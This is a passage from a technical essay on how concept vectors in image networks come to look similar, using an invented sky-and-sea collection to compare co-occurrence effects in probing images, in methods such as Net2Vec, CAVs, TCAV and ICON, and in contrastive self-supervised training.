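The same reasoning suggests another explanation for why the dog and cat vectors are close. If dogs and cats rarely share a photograph, cat pixels seldom count as "not dog", and the dog vector can keep features that both animals have, such as fur. Region-level vectors may group things of the same kind partly because such things often appear in separate photographs. Co-occurrence would then affect both methods, but in opposite directions. When two concepts often appear together, their image-level vectors would move closer and their region-level vectors would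 move apart. Parts would be an exception, because a muzzle lies inside the dog's outline and its pixels count as dog.

Researchers could test this explanation by changing what each vector learns from:

- For the region-level vectors, they could leave sky pixels out of the score for sea, and sea pixels out of the score for sky. If the explanation is right, the sky–sea cosine should rise.
- For the image-level vector, they could choose images in which sky says nothing about sea. The invented collection allows this: take all 200 sea images, 180 of which contain sky, and add 200 images without sea, 180 of which also contain sky. The vector for sea should move away from the vector for sky.

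Both tests would have to keep the rest of the method fixed, because the original region-level vectors used on-or-off activations while the image-level vectors used averages. That difference could also explain some of the disagreement.

### Where sky and sea end up

Fong and Vedaldi also used k-means to sort all their region-level vectors into 50 groups and all their image-level vectors into 75. K-means places each item in the group whose centre is nearest. They first scaled every vector to the same length and rescaled the space so that no direction dominated. The table shows which concepts share a group with sky, sea and boat.

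| Concept | Region-level group | Image-level group |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | White, blue, painted, cloud, candelabrum, ice rink | Tree, building, grass, ground, pole, fence |
| Sea | Grey, road, water, river, concrete, lake, pond, mountain pass | Mountain, water, boat, sand, land |
| Boat | Car, van, airplane, helmet, kettle and 37 others | Mountain, water, sea, sand, land |

At the region level, sky is grouped with the colours that skies usually have. Sea is grouped with other bodies of water, but also with roads and concrete, which are flat, often grey and low in the photograph. Appearance explains both groups better than co-occurrence does. At the image level, sky and sea are grouped with their surroundings. Boat shows the change most clearly, moving from a mixed group with many vehicles and vehicle parts to one with the sea and the shore.

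Sky and sea are in different groups at both region level and image level. At region level, the explanation above predicts this for two concepts that share most of their images. The image-level result is more surprising, because sky probably appears in most photographs of the sea. But sky also appears with trees, buildings and fences, so its presence is only weak evidence of sea. In the invented collection, sky is 2.25 times as common in sea images as in other images, while boats are 36 times as common. The image-level groups fit this pattern, which is also why boat and sea have a higher PMI than sky and sea.

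Sky and sea could be close together even though they are in separate groups. K-means assigns every concept to exactly one group, so two neighbours can fall on either side of a boundary, and the lists don't give the cosine for this pair. The group containing sky also contains a candelabrum, which is a reason not to read too much into any single group.

The supplement also has some evidence about early layers. In AlexNet's first layer, one filter was the best single match for more than 20 concepts, including aquarium, swimming pool, pool table, sea, water and lake. A pool table and the sea have nothing in common except perhaps a broad, even surface of a similar colour. The matches were poor. For sea, the overlap between the filter's response and the sea's outline was only about 5% of the total area the two covered. Sky was not on the list, so some other filter must have matched it better.

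### Adding and subtracting concepts

Adding and subtracting word vectors can give meaningful results. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Fong and Vedaldi tried the same with region-level vectors and found that the concept nearest to grass + blue − green was sky. They describe this as an analogy in which grass is to green as sky is to blue.

| Calculation | Nearest concepts |
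|---|---|
| Grass + blue − green | Sky 0.17, patio 0.10, greenhouse 0.10, purple 0.09, water 0.09 |
| Grass − green | Earth 0.22, path 0.21, brown 0.18, sand 0.16, patio 0.15 |
| Tree − wood | Plant 0.36, flower 0.29, brush 0.29, bush 0.28, green 0.25 |
| Person − torso | Foot 0.12, hand 0.10, grass 0.09, mountain pass 0.09, backpack 0.09 |

A cosine of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, so the result of the calculation is nearly at right angles to sky. If a random direction in a 256-dimensional space were compared with 682 others, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.20 and the fifth best about 0.15. Sky's score is therefore not high in itself, but it does stand out from the other concepts, because the next score is 0.10, a steeper drop than random directions would give. The ranking supports the claim that sky is closer to the result than other concepts are, but not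 the claim that grass with its colour changed is represented as sky.

Water's score of 0.09 is even weaker evidence. Patio and greenhouse score slightly higher, and in the last row "person" minus "torso" is just as close to "mountain pass".

Sky's first place can also be explained without an analogy, because sky and blue are already in the same region-level group and much of the sky in the photographs is presumably also labelled blue. Adding blue to almost anything might bring the result closer to sky. A simple control would be to list the nearest concepts to blue alone, or to blue plus an unrelated concept such as "chair". If sky still came first, its rank would not depend on grass or green.

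Even a convincing analogy would mainly be evidence about how things look. Sky and grass are both large natural expanses that differ in colour, so the calculation could work even in a network that represented only colour and texture.

### One vector per image

A single vector for "car" averages over parked cars that fill the frame and distant cars on a motorway. Mikriukov and colleagues call their alternative a local concept embedding. They use nearly the same fitting procedure as the region-level method in Net2Vec, but apply it to one image at a time:

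v = the weights that minimise loss( Σₖ vₖ × Aₖ , outline )

The sum gives a predicted outline for the concept in that image, and the loss compares it with the outline an annotator drew. A set of 500 photographs with one car each gives 500 car vectors, and researchers can study how these spread out and where they overlap with the vectors of other concepts. The study covered 3,212 outlines of 19 kinds of people, vehicles and animals in COCO. It used four image classifiers and two object detectors.

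The vectors for many concepts formed several clusters. Car vectors in the two detectors formed separate clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars, while those in the classifiers formed only the near and middle-distance clusters. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest this is because the classifiers learned from ImageNet, where one object usually fills the picture. The vectors for "person" formed clusters for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing, so these clusters reflect what surrounds a person as well as what a person looks like.

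Searches for similar vectors gave the same impression. The nearest matches for a person with a surfboard came from other scenes of surfing and water sports, and those for a cat beside a monitor came from other cats beside monitors or laptops. The shared context can also be looser than a human would choose. For example, a search from a baseball game returned people skiing.

Clusters often mixed concepts too. One measure of this is purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster. For COCO it ranged from 0.22 in the last tested layer of the detector DETR to 0.61 in the last tested layer of the classifier SWIN. Scores were higher for PASCAL VOC, a dataset with simpler scenes, but the best was only 0.72.

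To compare pairs of concepts, the study divided the smallest distance between any vector of one concept and any vector of the other by the largest distance within the two sets combined. The overlap between car, truck and bus was not limited to DETR. All six networks separated them poorly, along with bus and train, and cat and dog. These pairs are alike in too many ways to show which explanation is right. Other pairs were close only in some networks:

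- Sheep and horse, which Mikriukov and colleagues attribute to similarity in meaning.
- Boat and elephant, which they attribute to watery surroundings.
- Person and horse, which they attribute to frequent co-occurrence.

These attributions are plausible but untested. A single unusually close pair of vectors is also enough to give a low score on the distance measure. Some of the overlap between car, truck and bus came from annotators mistakenly giving the same vehicle two different labels. Two such labels produce almost identical vectors, and therefore a low score, whatever the network has learned.

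Boat and elephant are the most interesting pair because they are different kinds of things and don't look very similar. But the overlap between their vectors could come from the fitting method as well as from the network. A local vector captures what distinguishes an object from its background in one image. Suppose a layer has one number for boats, one for elephants and one for water. A vector that separates a boat from the water around it might be (1, 0, −1), and one that separates a wading elephant from the water might be (0, 1, −1). The boat and the elephant share no feature, but their vectors have a cosine of 0.5 because both subtract water. Using photographs of a boat on a trailer and an elephant on dry grass would remove that common part.

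The local vectors for sky and sea, by contrast, would tend to point in opposite directions, because each makes up much of the other's background in a seaside photograph.

### Car and person in street scenes

Another comparison uses networks trained by self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the images themselves rather than from labels. In *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning*, a conference paper from April 2026, Paulke, Hansen and colleagues trained the same network design in three such ways on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from 50 cities. Barlow Twins learns to produce matching representations of two altered views of an image, a denoising autoencoder learns to remove noise from an image, and relative patch location learns to tell where in the image a patch came from.

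The researchers then fitted local vectors for road, building, vegetation, car and person. They measured separation by dividing the average distance between concepts by the average distance within them.

| Training | Separability ratio | Clustering error |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 2.52 | 0.51 |
| Relative patch location | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| Barlow Twins | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 5.35 | 0 |

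The untrained network had a ratio of 2.52, so differences in colour and texture alone keep these concepts partly apart. Two of the training methods improved on that ratio only slightly, though the clustering errors show a larger gain. Paulke and colleagues also report that networks with better separation were better at outlining objects afterwards, but a comparison of only three training methods is weak evidence of a general link.

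In the networks trained with Barlow Twins and relative patch location, the vectors for car and person overlapped most. Paulke and colleagues attribute this to limited separation of meaning and to cars and people probably occurring in the same contexts, but they did not test this explanation. Cars probably appear with roads at least as often as with people, since road, building, vegetation and car together make up more than 79% of the pixels in Cityscapes. If co-occurrence were enough to cause overlap, car and road should overlap too.

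The denoising autoencoder is further evidence against a simple co-occurrence explanation. It learned from the same photographs of cars next to people, and its vectors separated all five concepts without error. Co-occurrence in the training images therefore didn't make overlap inevitable, although it may matter more for some training tasks than others. Size may also cause overlap, because the researchers shrank each photograph to 128 by 256 pixels, and at that scale a pedestrian and a distant car are both small shapes on a road. Comparing people in images without cars to cars in images without people would at least remove co-occurrence from the probing images.

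Mikriukov and colleagues found distinct sub-concepts, but this study did not. Shrinking the images may partly explain this, since the earlier sub-concepts depended on distance, activity and surroundings.

### Does overlap go with errors?

A model might confuse two concepts if their vectors overlap. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested this in versions of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3 with 7 to 12 billion parameters. These vision-language models take in images and text and answer in text.

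The study worked mainly with coloured shapes on a white background. For each of 36 combinations, such as "red square", the researchers averaged the activations from images that showed the shape alone in many positions. They then subtracted the average across all images to remove what the images had in common, which left one vector per combination. Vectors for objects with the same colour or the same shape were closer than vectors for objects that shared neither. Co-occurrence in these probing images cannot explain this difference, because every colour appeared equally often with every shape.

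The researchers also trained classifiers to detect each concept and used the classifiers' directions as vectors. To test whether a vector affected the model's answers, they took photographs of coloured objects, replaced the part of the activations that lay along one colour's vector with an equal amount along another's, and asked the model what colour the object was. With averaged vectors, the models reported the new colour in 85% to 96% of cases. With the classifiers' directions, two of the three models did so in only 3.7% of cases, although the classifiers detected the colours almost perfectly. A direction that separates two concepts is therefore not necessarily one that the model uses, which is another reason to be cautious about the neighbours in Net2Vec.

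In the main test, each image contained 2 to 40 shapes, and the models had to determine whether a particular one, such as a purple heart, was present. For each image, Savietto and colleagues found the distractor whose vector was most similar to the target's. Accuracy fell as this similarity rose. The models both missed targets and reported ones that were absent.

| | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
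| Correlation when the target is present | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.97 |
| Correlation when the target is absent | −0.83 | −0.88 | −0.69 |

These correlations are between similarity and average accuracy in groups of trials, so they are weak evidence of how well overlap predicts any single answer. Overlap is also hard to distinguish from resemblance here. The vectors for a purple star and a purple heart are close because both are purple, and people also find it harder to pick out an object among others that share its features. A count of shared features might predict the errors nearly as well as overlap does.

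A second task better distinguishes hue distance from concept-vector similarity. The models saw several coloured squares and had to choose the one closest to a target colour. The researchers tested how well each measure predicted a model's confidence. Vector similarity had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.84 with confidence, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for hue distance. The two measures were about equally good at predicting which square the model would choose. The vectors therefore carry information about the model's uncertainty beyond what hue provides, although this is still a correlation. Showing that overlap between vectors causes errors would require changing the overlap without changing the images.

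To extend this test to sky and sea, one could show a model photographs of open sky and ask whether they contain any sea. If the two vectors overlap, the model should sometimes answer yes. But it could also answer yes because it has learned that sea often appears with sky, or because the lower part of a hazy sky looks like water. Such an error would show that the relation between the two concepts affects the model's answers, without showing where the relation came from.

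## Does the similarity lie in the model or in the images used to probe it?

When most photographs of the sea also show sky, an image-level vector for sea can tilt towards sky, even in a network that keeps the two concepts completely separate. The invented collection of 1,000 images shows how large this effect can be.

### A high cosine from separate directions

Suppose a layer's directions for sky and sea are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Each concept, when present in an image, shifts the activations by one unit along its direction. Everything else in the image adds random noise unrelated to either concept.

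A researcher who doesn't know these directions can estimate the one for sea by averaging the activations of images with sea and subtracting the average for images without it. Over many images the noise cancels out, but sky does not. Sky is in 90% of the sea images and 40% of the others, so the subtraction leaves half a unit of sky:

vector for sea = sea + (0.90 − 0.40) × sky = sea + 0.5 sky

Sea is in 180 of the 500 sky images (36%) and 20 of the 500 images without sky (4%), which gives:

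vector for sky = sky + (0.36 − 0.04) × sea = sky + 0.32 sea

The cosine between the two estimates is:

(0.5 + 0.32) / (√(1 + 0.5²) × √(1 + 0.32²)) = 0.70

All of this similarity comes from the probing images. Now suppose the researcher collects 250 images with both concepts, 250 with only sky, 250 with only sea and 250 with neither. Sky is in half of the images with sea and half of those without, so its contribution cancels in the subtraction. The two vectors match the layer's own directions, and their cosine is 0.

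Unbalanced images also distort real similarity. If the layer's own directions had a cosine of 0.3, the original collection would give 0.82, and if they had a cosine of −0.3, it would give 0.51. The measured value still rises with the true one, but recovering the true value would require counts for every concept the layer encodes.

### Why a classifier leaks less

Many researchers train a classifier instead of subtracting averages. One simple kind is a least-squares probe, which chooses its weights so that the weighted sum of activations is as close as possible to 1 for images with sea and 0 for images without. If the noise has variance s in every direction, the weights have this ratio:

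sky weight / sea weight = 0.08s / (0.0336 + 0.16s)

The 0.08 is the covariance of sky and sea, which is the share of images with both (0.18) minus the share expected by chance (0.10). The 0.16 is the variance of sea, 0.2 × 0.8. The 0.0336 is 0.25 × 0.16 − 0.08², where 0.25 is the variance of sky, 0.5 × 0.5. The same steps give the weight of sea in the vector for sky.

| Noise variance | Sky in the vector for sea | Sea in the vector for sky | Cosine |
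|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Without noise, an image's position along the sea direction is enough to determine whether it contains sea, so information about sky doesn't improve the probe. Noise makes that position less reliable, so the presence of sky becomes useful evidence. At a variance of 1, the typical random shift is as large as the shift caused by sea.

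The leak improves the probe's predictions, so training the probe more carefully won't remove it. Using balanced images removes it at any noise level, because sky then carries no information about sea. The coloured shapes that Savietto and colleagues used were balanced in this way.

### What counts as "not sea"

The vector also depends on the images without the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced CAVs, using a classifier trained on examples of the concept and a negative set, such as random photographs. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) treat the CAV as a random vector and derive its mean and covariance from the two sets of images. They warn that the CAV can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of negatives, a problem earlier work had largely overlooked.

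In the worked example, we can keep the network and the 200 sea images fixed and change only the negatives. The table uses the difference of averages.

| Images without sea | Share with sky | Vector for sea | Cosine with the layer's sky direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other 800 in the collection | 40% | sea + 0.5 sky | 0.45 |
| Indoor photographs | 0% | sea + 0.9 sky | 0.67 |
| Landscapes under open sky | 100% | sea − 0.1 sky | −0.10 |

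With landscapes as negatives, the vector for sea even points slightly away from sky.

Two concepts can also look similar because they share a negative set. Suppose the average activations for two concepts and for their shared negatives are three vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. Subtracting the negatives' average from each concept's average gives two vectors with a cosine of 0.5, although the cosine between the original concept averages is 0.

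*Explaining Explainability* reports a possible case of similarity that comes from the probe images, in a network that classifies photographs of skin. The network's vectors for regular and irregular vascular structures should differ, since the labels are opposites. When both vectors were trained against images labelled as having no such structures, the regular vector had a cosine of 0.11 with the irregular one and zero or less with every other concept. The researchers suspect that sharing these negative images made the two vectors more similar. The pattern disappeared when the negatives were random images.

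The result is ambiguous for two reasons. First, a classifier that separates either regular or irregular structures from "absent" may just learn to detect that structures are present, which is a real similarity between the two concepts. Second, the classifiers with random negatives were right only 50% to 65% of the time on the medical concepts, so their vectors may have been too noisy to show any pattern.

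### Red triangles

The same researchers tested entanglement under more control with Elements, a synthetic dataset of shapes that vary in colour, texture and other properties. They trained a separate network on each of three versions and compared its vectors for "red" and "triangle":

- When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, the vectors had no positive association.
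- When triangles were the only red shapes, the vectors had a small positive association.
- When red and triangle only ever occurred together, the two vectors were almost as similar as repeated vectors for the same concept.

Co-occurrence clearly produced the overlap, but the comparison doesn't show whether it did so through training or probing. The negative probing images resembled each network's training images, so both apparently changed between versions. Researchers could separate the two effects by swapping the probing images, so that the network trained with only red triangles is probed with balanced images and vice versa. If the overlap then appeared only in the red-triangle network, it would come from training. If it appeared only in the balanced network, it would come from probing.

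The same question arises for pairs with negative cosines. In Elements, vectors for different colours often pointed in partly opposite directions, and the researchers conclude that the network encodes "red" partly as "not blue" and "not green". But the probing images can also produce this pattern. Suppose each image had exactly one of three equally common colours, and the network gave the colours perpendicular directions. Subtracting the average for all other images from the average for red images would then give red − ½ blue − ½ green. Any two colour vectors calculated this way have a cosine of −0.5. Elements images contain several shapes, so one image can include more than one colour, and the effect should be weaker.

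The paper also gives a strict formal definition of entanglement. One concept's vector is entangled with a second concept if every image containing the second concept scores higher along that vector than every image without it. In the noise-free version of the worked example, the vector for sea gives a score of 0.5 to images with only sky and 1 to images with only sea. Because the 20 images of sea without sky score higher than the images with only sky, the sea vector does not count as entangled with sky, even though the cosine between the two concepts' vectors is 0.70. The experiments instead measure average cosines, which can reflect partial overlap.

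Overlap of this kind can also mislead a test of what a network uses. TCAV, the testing procedure built on CAVs, asks how a small step along a concept vector would change the network's score for a class:

TCAV score = share of the class's images for which the step raises the class score

Suppose a class score depends only on sky, and a researcher uses the vector sea + 0.5 sky to test for sea. Moving along this vector adds some sky, which raises the class score, so sea gets the maximum TCAV score of 1. A vector with only 0.01 of sky would get the same result, because TCAV measures how often the class score rises, not by how much.

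In Elements, the network trained on the version where only triangles could be red had high TCAV scores for red for the class "striped triangles", even though colour isn't part of that class's definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so the researchers think it unlikely that it used red. Perfect accuracy shows that the network didn't need red, but it could still have used red as extra evidence for a triangle. Testing the network on striped red squares, which that version excludes, would check this directly.

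### Replacing the background

With photographs, researchers can cut out an object and paste it onto different backgrounds. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues did this in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) for 20 concepts from Pascal VOC and 50 from a subset of ImageNet with object outlines. They studied five image classifiers and two object detectors. They either fitted one region-level vector per concept or averaged the vectors fitted to individual images.

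Their first test used vectors fitted to ordinary photographs. The researchers pasted new test objects onto scenes from Places205, a collection of labelled places, and measured how well each vector outlined the object. The score was the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area the two covered. The table shows how this score changed on particular backgrounds compared with arbitrary ones, using the averaged vectors in a late layer. Each figure is an average over the seven networks.

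| Concept | Water | Field | Open land | Indoors | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | +18.5% | +20.3% | +20.6% | −27.6% | −3.8% |
| Train | +2.4% | +10.0% | +10.5% | −16.9% | −4.4% |
| Cow | +2.4% | +7.6% | +4.5% | −14.4% | +0.5% |
| Dog | +2.7% | +4.9% | +1.9% | −3.0% | +0.2% |
| Cat | −0.9% | −1.5% | −6.2% | +6.9% | +0.5% |
| TV monitor | −3.6% | +3.4% | +2.2% | +5.7% | −5.4% |

Of the 20 Pascal concepts, boat gained the most from water, but it gained slightly more from fields and open land, where boats are rare. Plain backgrounds probably make a boat easier to outline, whatever they show, so the gain from water may not mean that the boat vector partly represents the sea. Cats are better evidence of learned context, because indoor scenes improved the score for cats but made most objects harder to find.

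Schwalbe and colleagues emphasise that vectors for wild animals do worse on roads, which could matter for self-driving cars. But the effect they measured was small for many animals. On roads, the averaged vectors' scores fell by 2.4% for the red fox and 2.8% for the African elephant, and rose by 0.1% for the wild boar.

The researchers then fitted new vectors to objects on random backgrounds to find out whether the bias came from the concept images or the network. If the new vectors do better, the original concept images caused at least part of the problem. Any difficulty that remains may come from bias in the network's own representation.

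The new vectors performed clearly better than the old ones on random backgrounds, and as well or nearly as well on the original photographs. One new background per image was enough. Cow, dog and dining table were among the concepts that improved consistently, which suggests that their original photographs had biased the vectors.

Scenes of machinery lowered the scores for nearly every concept, and the researchers suggest that the scenes' rich texture may be the reason. This result is harder to interpret because a cluttered engine room could make an object hard to detect even for a network with no bias about where the object belongs.

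Random backgrounds also don't produce a single neutral vector for a concept. The researchers tried whole scenes, patchworks of up to eight scenes, and backgrounds from an image generator, and each gave a noticeably different vector for the same concept. The vectors from whole scenes and patchworks agreed only slightly better than the other pairs, even though both used the same photographs. The study only compared vectors for the same concept, so it doesn't show whether different concepts move closer together or further apart.

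Random backgrounds could raise the cosine between sky and sea, because a region-level vector for sea would no longer have to exclude the sky around it. The replacement scenes would need labels for sky, since unnoticed sky in a pasted background would bring back the same problem.

### Decodable and used

Researchers often treat a concept as present in a layer if it is decodable, meaning that a classifier can detect it from the layer's activations. *FastCAV* (2025) states the usual criterion, which is that a network has learned a concept by a given layer if that layer's activations can be used to separate the concept's images from random ones.

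But a concept can be decodable from a layer that contains nothing specific to it. If a layer responded only to sky, a classifier that answered "sea" whenever sky was present would be right for 90% of the sea images and 60% of the others, or 75% on a test with equal numbers of each. If the negatives were indoor photographs with no sky in them, its accuracy would be 95%.

Even if the layer encodes a concept, that concept may not affect the network's output. A later review notes that removing a decodable property in language models often left the predictions unchanged. The network uses a concept only if changing the concept's representation changes the output.

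### Dividing a layer among several concepts

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, the source of that review, trace many misleading scores to the practice of testing one concept at a time. Their method, ICON, analyses all the labelled concepts together with the outcome that the network predicts. It divides the variance of a layer, meaning how much its activations differ between images, among them. It works as follows:

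1. Put every concept label and every activation on a common scale.
2. Use partial least squares to find a weighted mix of activations and a weighted mix of concepts that vary together as strongly as possible.
3. Subtract from each table what its own mix accounts for, and look for another pair of mixes in the remainder. Stop when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance between activations and concepts.
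4. Within each pair, rank the concepts by the size of their weights. Add them in that order to a regression that predicts the activation mix, and credit each concept only with the variance that earlier ones did not explain.
5. Add up each concept's credit across the pairs and express it as a share of the layer's total variance. Whatever is left counts as unexplained.

Step 2 looks for the weights u and v that maximise

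Cov(Hu, Cv), with ‖u‖ = ‖v‖ = 1

where H is the table of activations and C is the table of concepts and outcome.

The layer that responds only to sky shows why the order matters. The labels for sky and sea have a correlation of 0.4 in the invented collection, so sea alone appears to explain 0.4², or 16%, of the layer's variance. In ICON, sky has the larger weight and enters the regression first, where it explains all of the variance and leaves none for sea to explain.

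Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated images for which they could calculate each concept's true importance. They trained 90 networks and used a pool of 100 concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the images. They measured error on a scale from 0, for a perfect division of importance, to 1, for complete disagreement.

| Layer | ICON | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
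| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The best alternative in the last two rows was partial R², a standard statistic that measures how much explained variance is lost when one concept is removed from a regression on all of them. Like ICON, it accounts for the other concepts, but it needed about 5,000 images to match ICON's accuracy in the layer before the output, while ICON levelled off at about 250. ICON's main advantage over partial R² therefore seems to be that it works with small samples.

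The comparison with probes and CAVs is less fair, because their scores don't measure shares of variance, so part of their error reflects the difference in scale. How their scores change with correlation is more informative. As the correlation between irrelevant and real concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance scores of the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes and by at most 1.2 with ICON.

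### An artifact that the network never saw

The most direct evidence that probing images can create a false result comes from a skin-cancer classifier. Rane and colleagues trained a network only on photographs with no visible microscope lens. They then inserted artificial lenses into between 10% and 90% of the test images of melanoma, a type of skin cancer. The correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94.

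The network could not have learned that a lens indicates melanoma. Yet in its last two layers, the linear probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation between lens and melanoma, to as much as 12% of the total for all artifacts and diagnoses. ICON's score for the lens was below 1% of the total in every test.

The unfamiliar lenses may have altered the activations slightly, so the true importance may not be exactly zero. But the network was the same throughout, so the increase in the probe's score must have come from the test images. The mechanism is probably the same as in the sky example. The network represents melanoma, and the probe can use that representation to predict the lens.

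A second test is closer to the case of sky and sea because it links two concepts rather than a concept and a diagnosis. The researchers took a network that had learned to rely somewhat on the lens and added a timestamp to a growing share of the lens images. No training image had contained a timestamp. ICON's score for the timestamp was again below 1%, while scores based on CAVs reached about 9% to 11%.

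One of the CAV methods subtracts averages instead of training a classifier. Its developers argued that this would make it less vulnerable to correlated concepts, but its score for the timestamp stayed at about 9%. In the worked example, subtracting averages also picks up more of the correlated concept than a least-squares probe does. But that example assumes that the noise in different directions is uncorrelated, and a classifier may lose its advantage when it isn't.

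A method that gave every artifact a low score would also pass these tests. To rule this out, Rane and colleagues trained ten networks with lenses in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images and examined them all with the same test set. The share of the output that ICON attributed to the lens rose from about 0% to 43%.

The clean network also illustrates the difference between encoding a concept and using it. Its early layers encoded the lens, as expected of a visible object, but its later layers filtered it out. In a network trained with lenses in 40% of the melanoma images, the lens kept a large share through to the output. A concept that is still present at the output is more likely to affect the prediction, although ICON only observes the activations and doesn't intervene on them.

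For this reason, Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's results by other means. In their ICON analysis, sex appeared to be the main influence on a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy. When they trained another network on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This supports ICON's result, and the check required balancing the training data as well as the test data.

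### What ICON assumes

ICON can detect only linear relations, and it can divide the variance only among the concepts it receives. If nobody had labelled sky in the example above, ICON would have given sea the full 16%. The original COCO labels omit sky, so using them would risk this mistake.

ICON reports how much variance remains unexplained, which was about 80% or more in every hidden layer of the skin-cancer networks. The percentages for the lens exclude this portion, so they compare the labelled concepts with one another and provide little information about the layer as a whole. The unexplained part could contain missing concepts or non-linear traces of the labelled ones, and ICON can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities.

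The rule for shared variance can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose a layer consists of one number, equal to the sky label plus 0.9 times the sea label, with both labels on the same scale. Sky is stronger, so it enters the regression first and receives 73% of the variance, leaving 27% for sea. If the strengths were reversed, sea would receive the 73%. Rane and colleagues describe the rule as a convention, because the data cannot determine which concept the shared variance belongs to. The rule suits a search for shortcuts, where avoiding false alarms is important, but it could hide a real relation between two concepts of nearly equal strength.

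ICON can show that a layer contains information about sea beyond what sky accounts for, but unlike cosine similarity, it doesn't measure how close the two concepts' directions are.

### What balanced probing can establish

Balancing the images removes the correlation between the sky and sea labels, so that correlation can't make their vectors similar. If a cosine of 0.70 then falls to 0, the correlation probably caused the similarity. If the cosine stays high, the correlation isn't enough to explain the similarity, which more likely lies in the network.

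Balancing sea and sky doesn't balance every feature that appears with them. Suppose the layer has a separate direction for the horizon, which appears in every image with both sea and sky and in no others. In the balanced set of 1,000 images, half of the sea images and half of the sky images would have a horizon, while images without sea or without sky would have none. The vectors would be sea + 0.5 horizon and sky + 0.5 horizon, with a cosine of 0.2. Researchers can't balance the horizon separately, because it exists only where sea and sky meet.

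Some combinations are also rare or missing. In their study of brain age, Rane and colleagues could not build a balanced test of employment status because some age groups had no people in one of the employment categories. The invented collection has only 20 images of sea without sky, which limits a balanced set to 80 images. In a layer with 256 numbers and a noise variance of 0.1, random error in a set that small would lower a true cosine of 0.5 to about 0.22. With 1,000 balanced images, the cosine would be about 0.45. A low cosine from a small balanced set is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are separate.

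Instead of discarding most of their images, researchers can use a regression that predicts the activations from both labels at once. With all 1,000 original images, the estimate would be about 0.38. But this assumes that sea shifts the activations by the same amount with or without sky, and 20 images are too few to check that well. Photographs of sea without sky are also unusual in other ways. Many would be taken from directly above, so the sea itself would look different.

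Even a large, carefully balanced set of probe images would show only that the network represents sky and sea similarly. It would not show whether this is because they share a colour or because they appear together in the training images.

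## Does training itself put object co-occurrence into the representation?

Self-supervised learning can put co-occurrence directly into a network's representation. In the most common form, the network learns to represent two altered views of the same photograph similarly. If one view shows the sky and the other the sea, training makes the network's representations of sky and sea more similar, even without labels.

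### Two crops of one photograph

Contrastive learning is the version with the clearest mathematics. For each photograph, the training program cuts out two random rectangles, called crops, and may also flip them, blur them or change their colours. The two resulting views form a positive pair, and views of different photographs form negative pairs. Each view passes through the backbone, which is the main feature extractor, and then through the projection head, a small network that researchers usually discard after training. The usual loss for a view a with partner b is:

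loss = −log [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / Σₓ exp(s(a, x)/τ) ]

Here s is the similarity between two outputs of the projection head, usually their cosine, and τ is a fixed number. The sum covers b and all the negatives, so the loss falls when a becomes more similar to b than to views of other photographs.

The method works most obviously when both crops show the same object. *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021) notes that they usually do in ImageNet. In busier photographs, the method can match different objects when the two crops don't overlap. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) points out that the crops need not show the same category.

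Even in ImageNet, two crops of the same photograph often show different things. Aubret and colleagues, who found that cut-out kites, surfboards and boats clustered together in DINO, used a trained classifier to label the crops in a million ImageNet pairs. At the usual setting, which lets a crop cover as little as 8% of the photograph, about 15% of the pairs were semantically inconsistent, such as a mug paired with food or grass paired with a hedgehog. Their upper bound counted every pair with different labels, while their lower bound counted only pairs in which neither crop's label was among the other's five most likely. The lower bound allows for confusion between similar classes, but a classifier can also misread a small crop of a single object, so 15% is a rough figure.

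### Why the ideal score is PMI

Suppose a network sees pairs of views and has to judge whether each pair comes from one photograph. If a share q of the pairs do, the odds for a particular pair are:

odds = [ q × p(a, b) ] / [ (1 − q) × p(a) × p(b) ]

p(a, b) is the probability that one photograph yields both views, and p(a) × p(b) is the probability that two independently chosen photographs yield them. The network makes the best possible judgments when its score equals the logarithm of these odds:

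score(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ] + log [ q / (1 − q) ]

The first term is PMI, and the second is the same for every pair.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives this derivation and a similar one for the loss in the previous section, where the network has to pick a's partner from a set of candidates. To guess best, the network weights each candidate b by p(b given a)/p(b), and the logarithm of that weight is again PMI. Only the relative weights matter, so the score can equal PMI plus any constant. A τ other than 1 also rescales the score.

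In the invented collection of 1,000 images, suppose a crop of any photograph containing sky shows the sky with some fixed probability, and likewise for sea and boats. Suppose also that the two crops are independent once the photograph is chosen. The fixed probabilities then cancel from the numerator and denominator, so sky and sea keep their ratio of 1.8 and PMI of 0.85 bits. With three negative pairs for every positive one, all the scores would fall by 1.58 bits and their order would stay the same.

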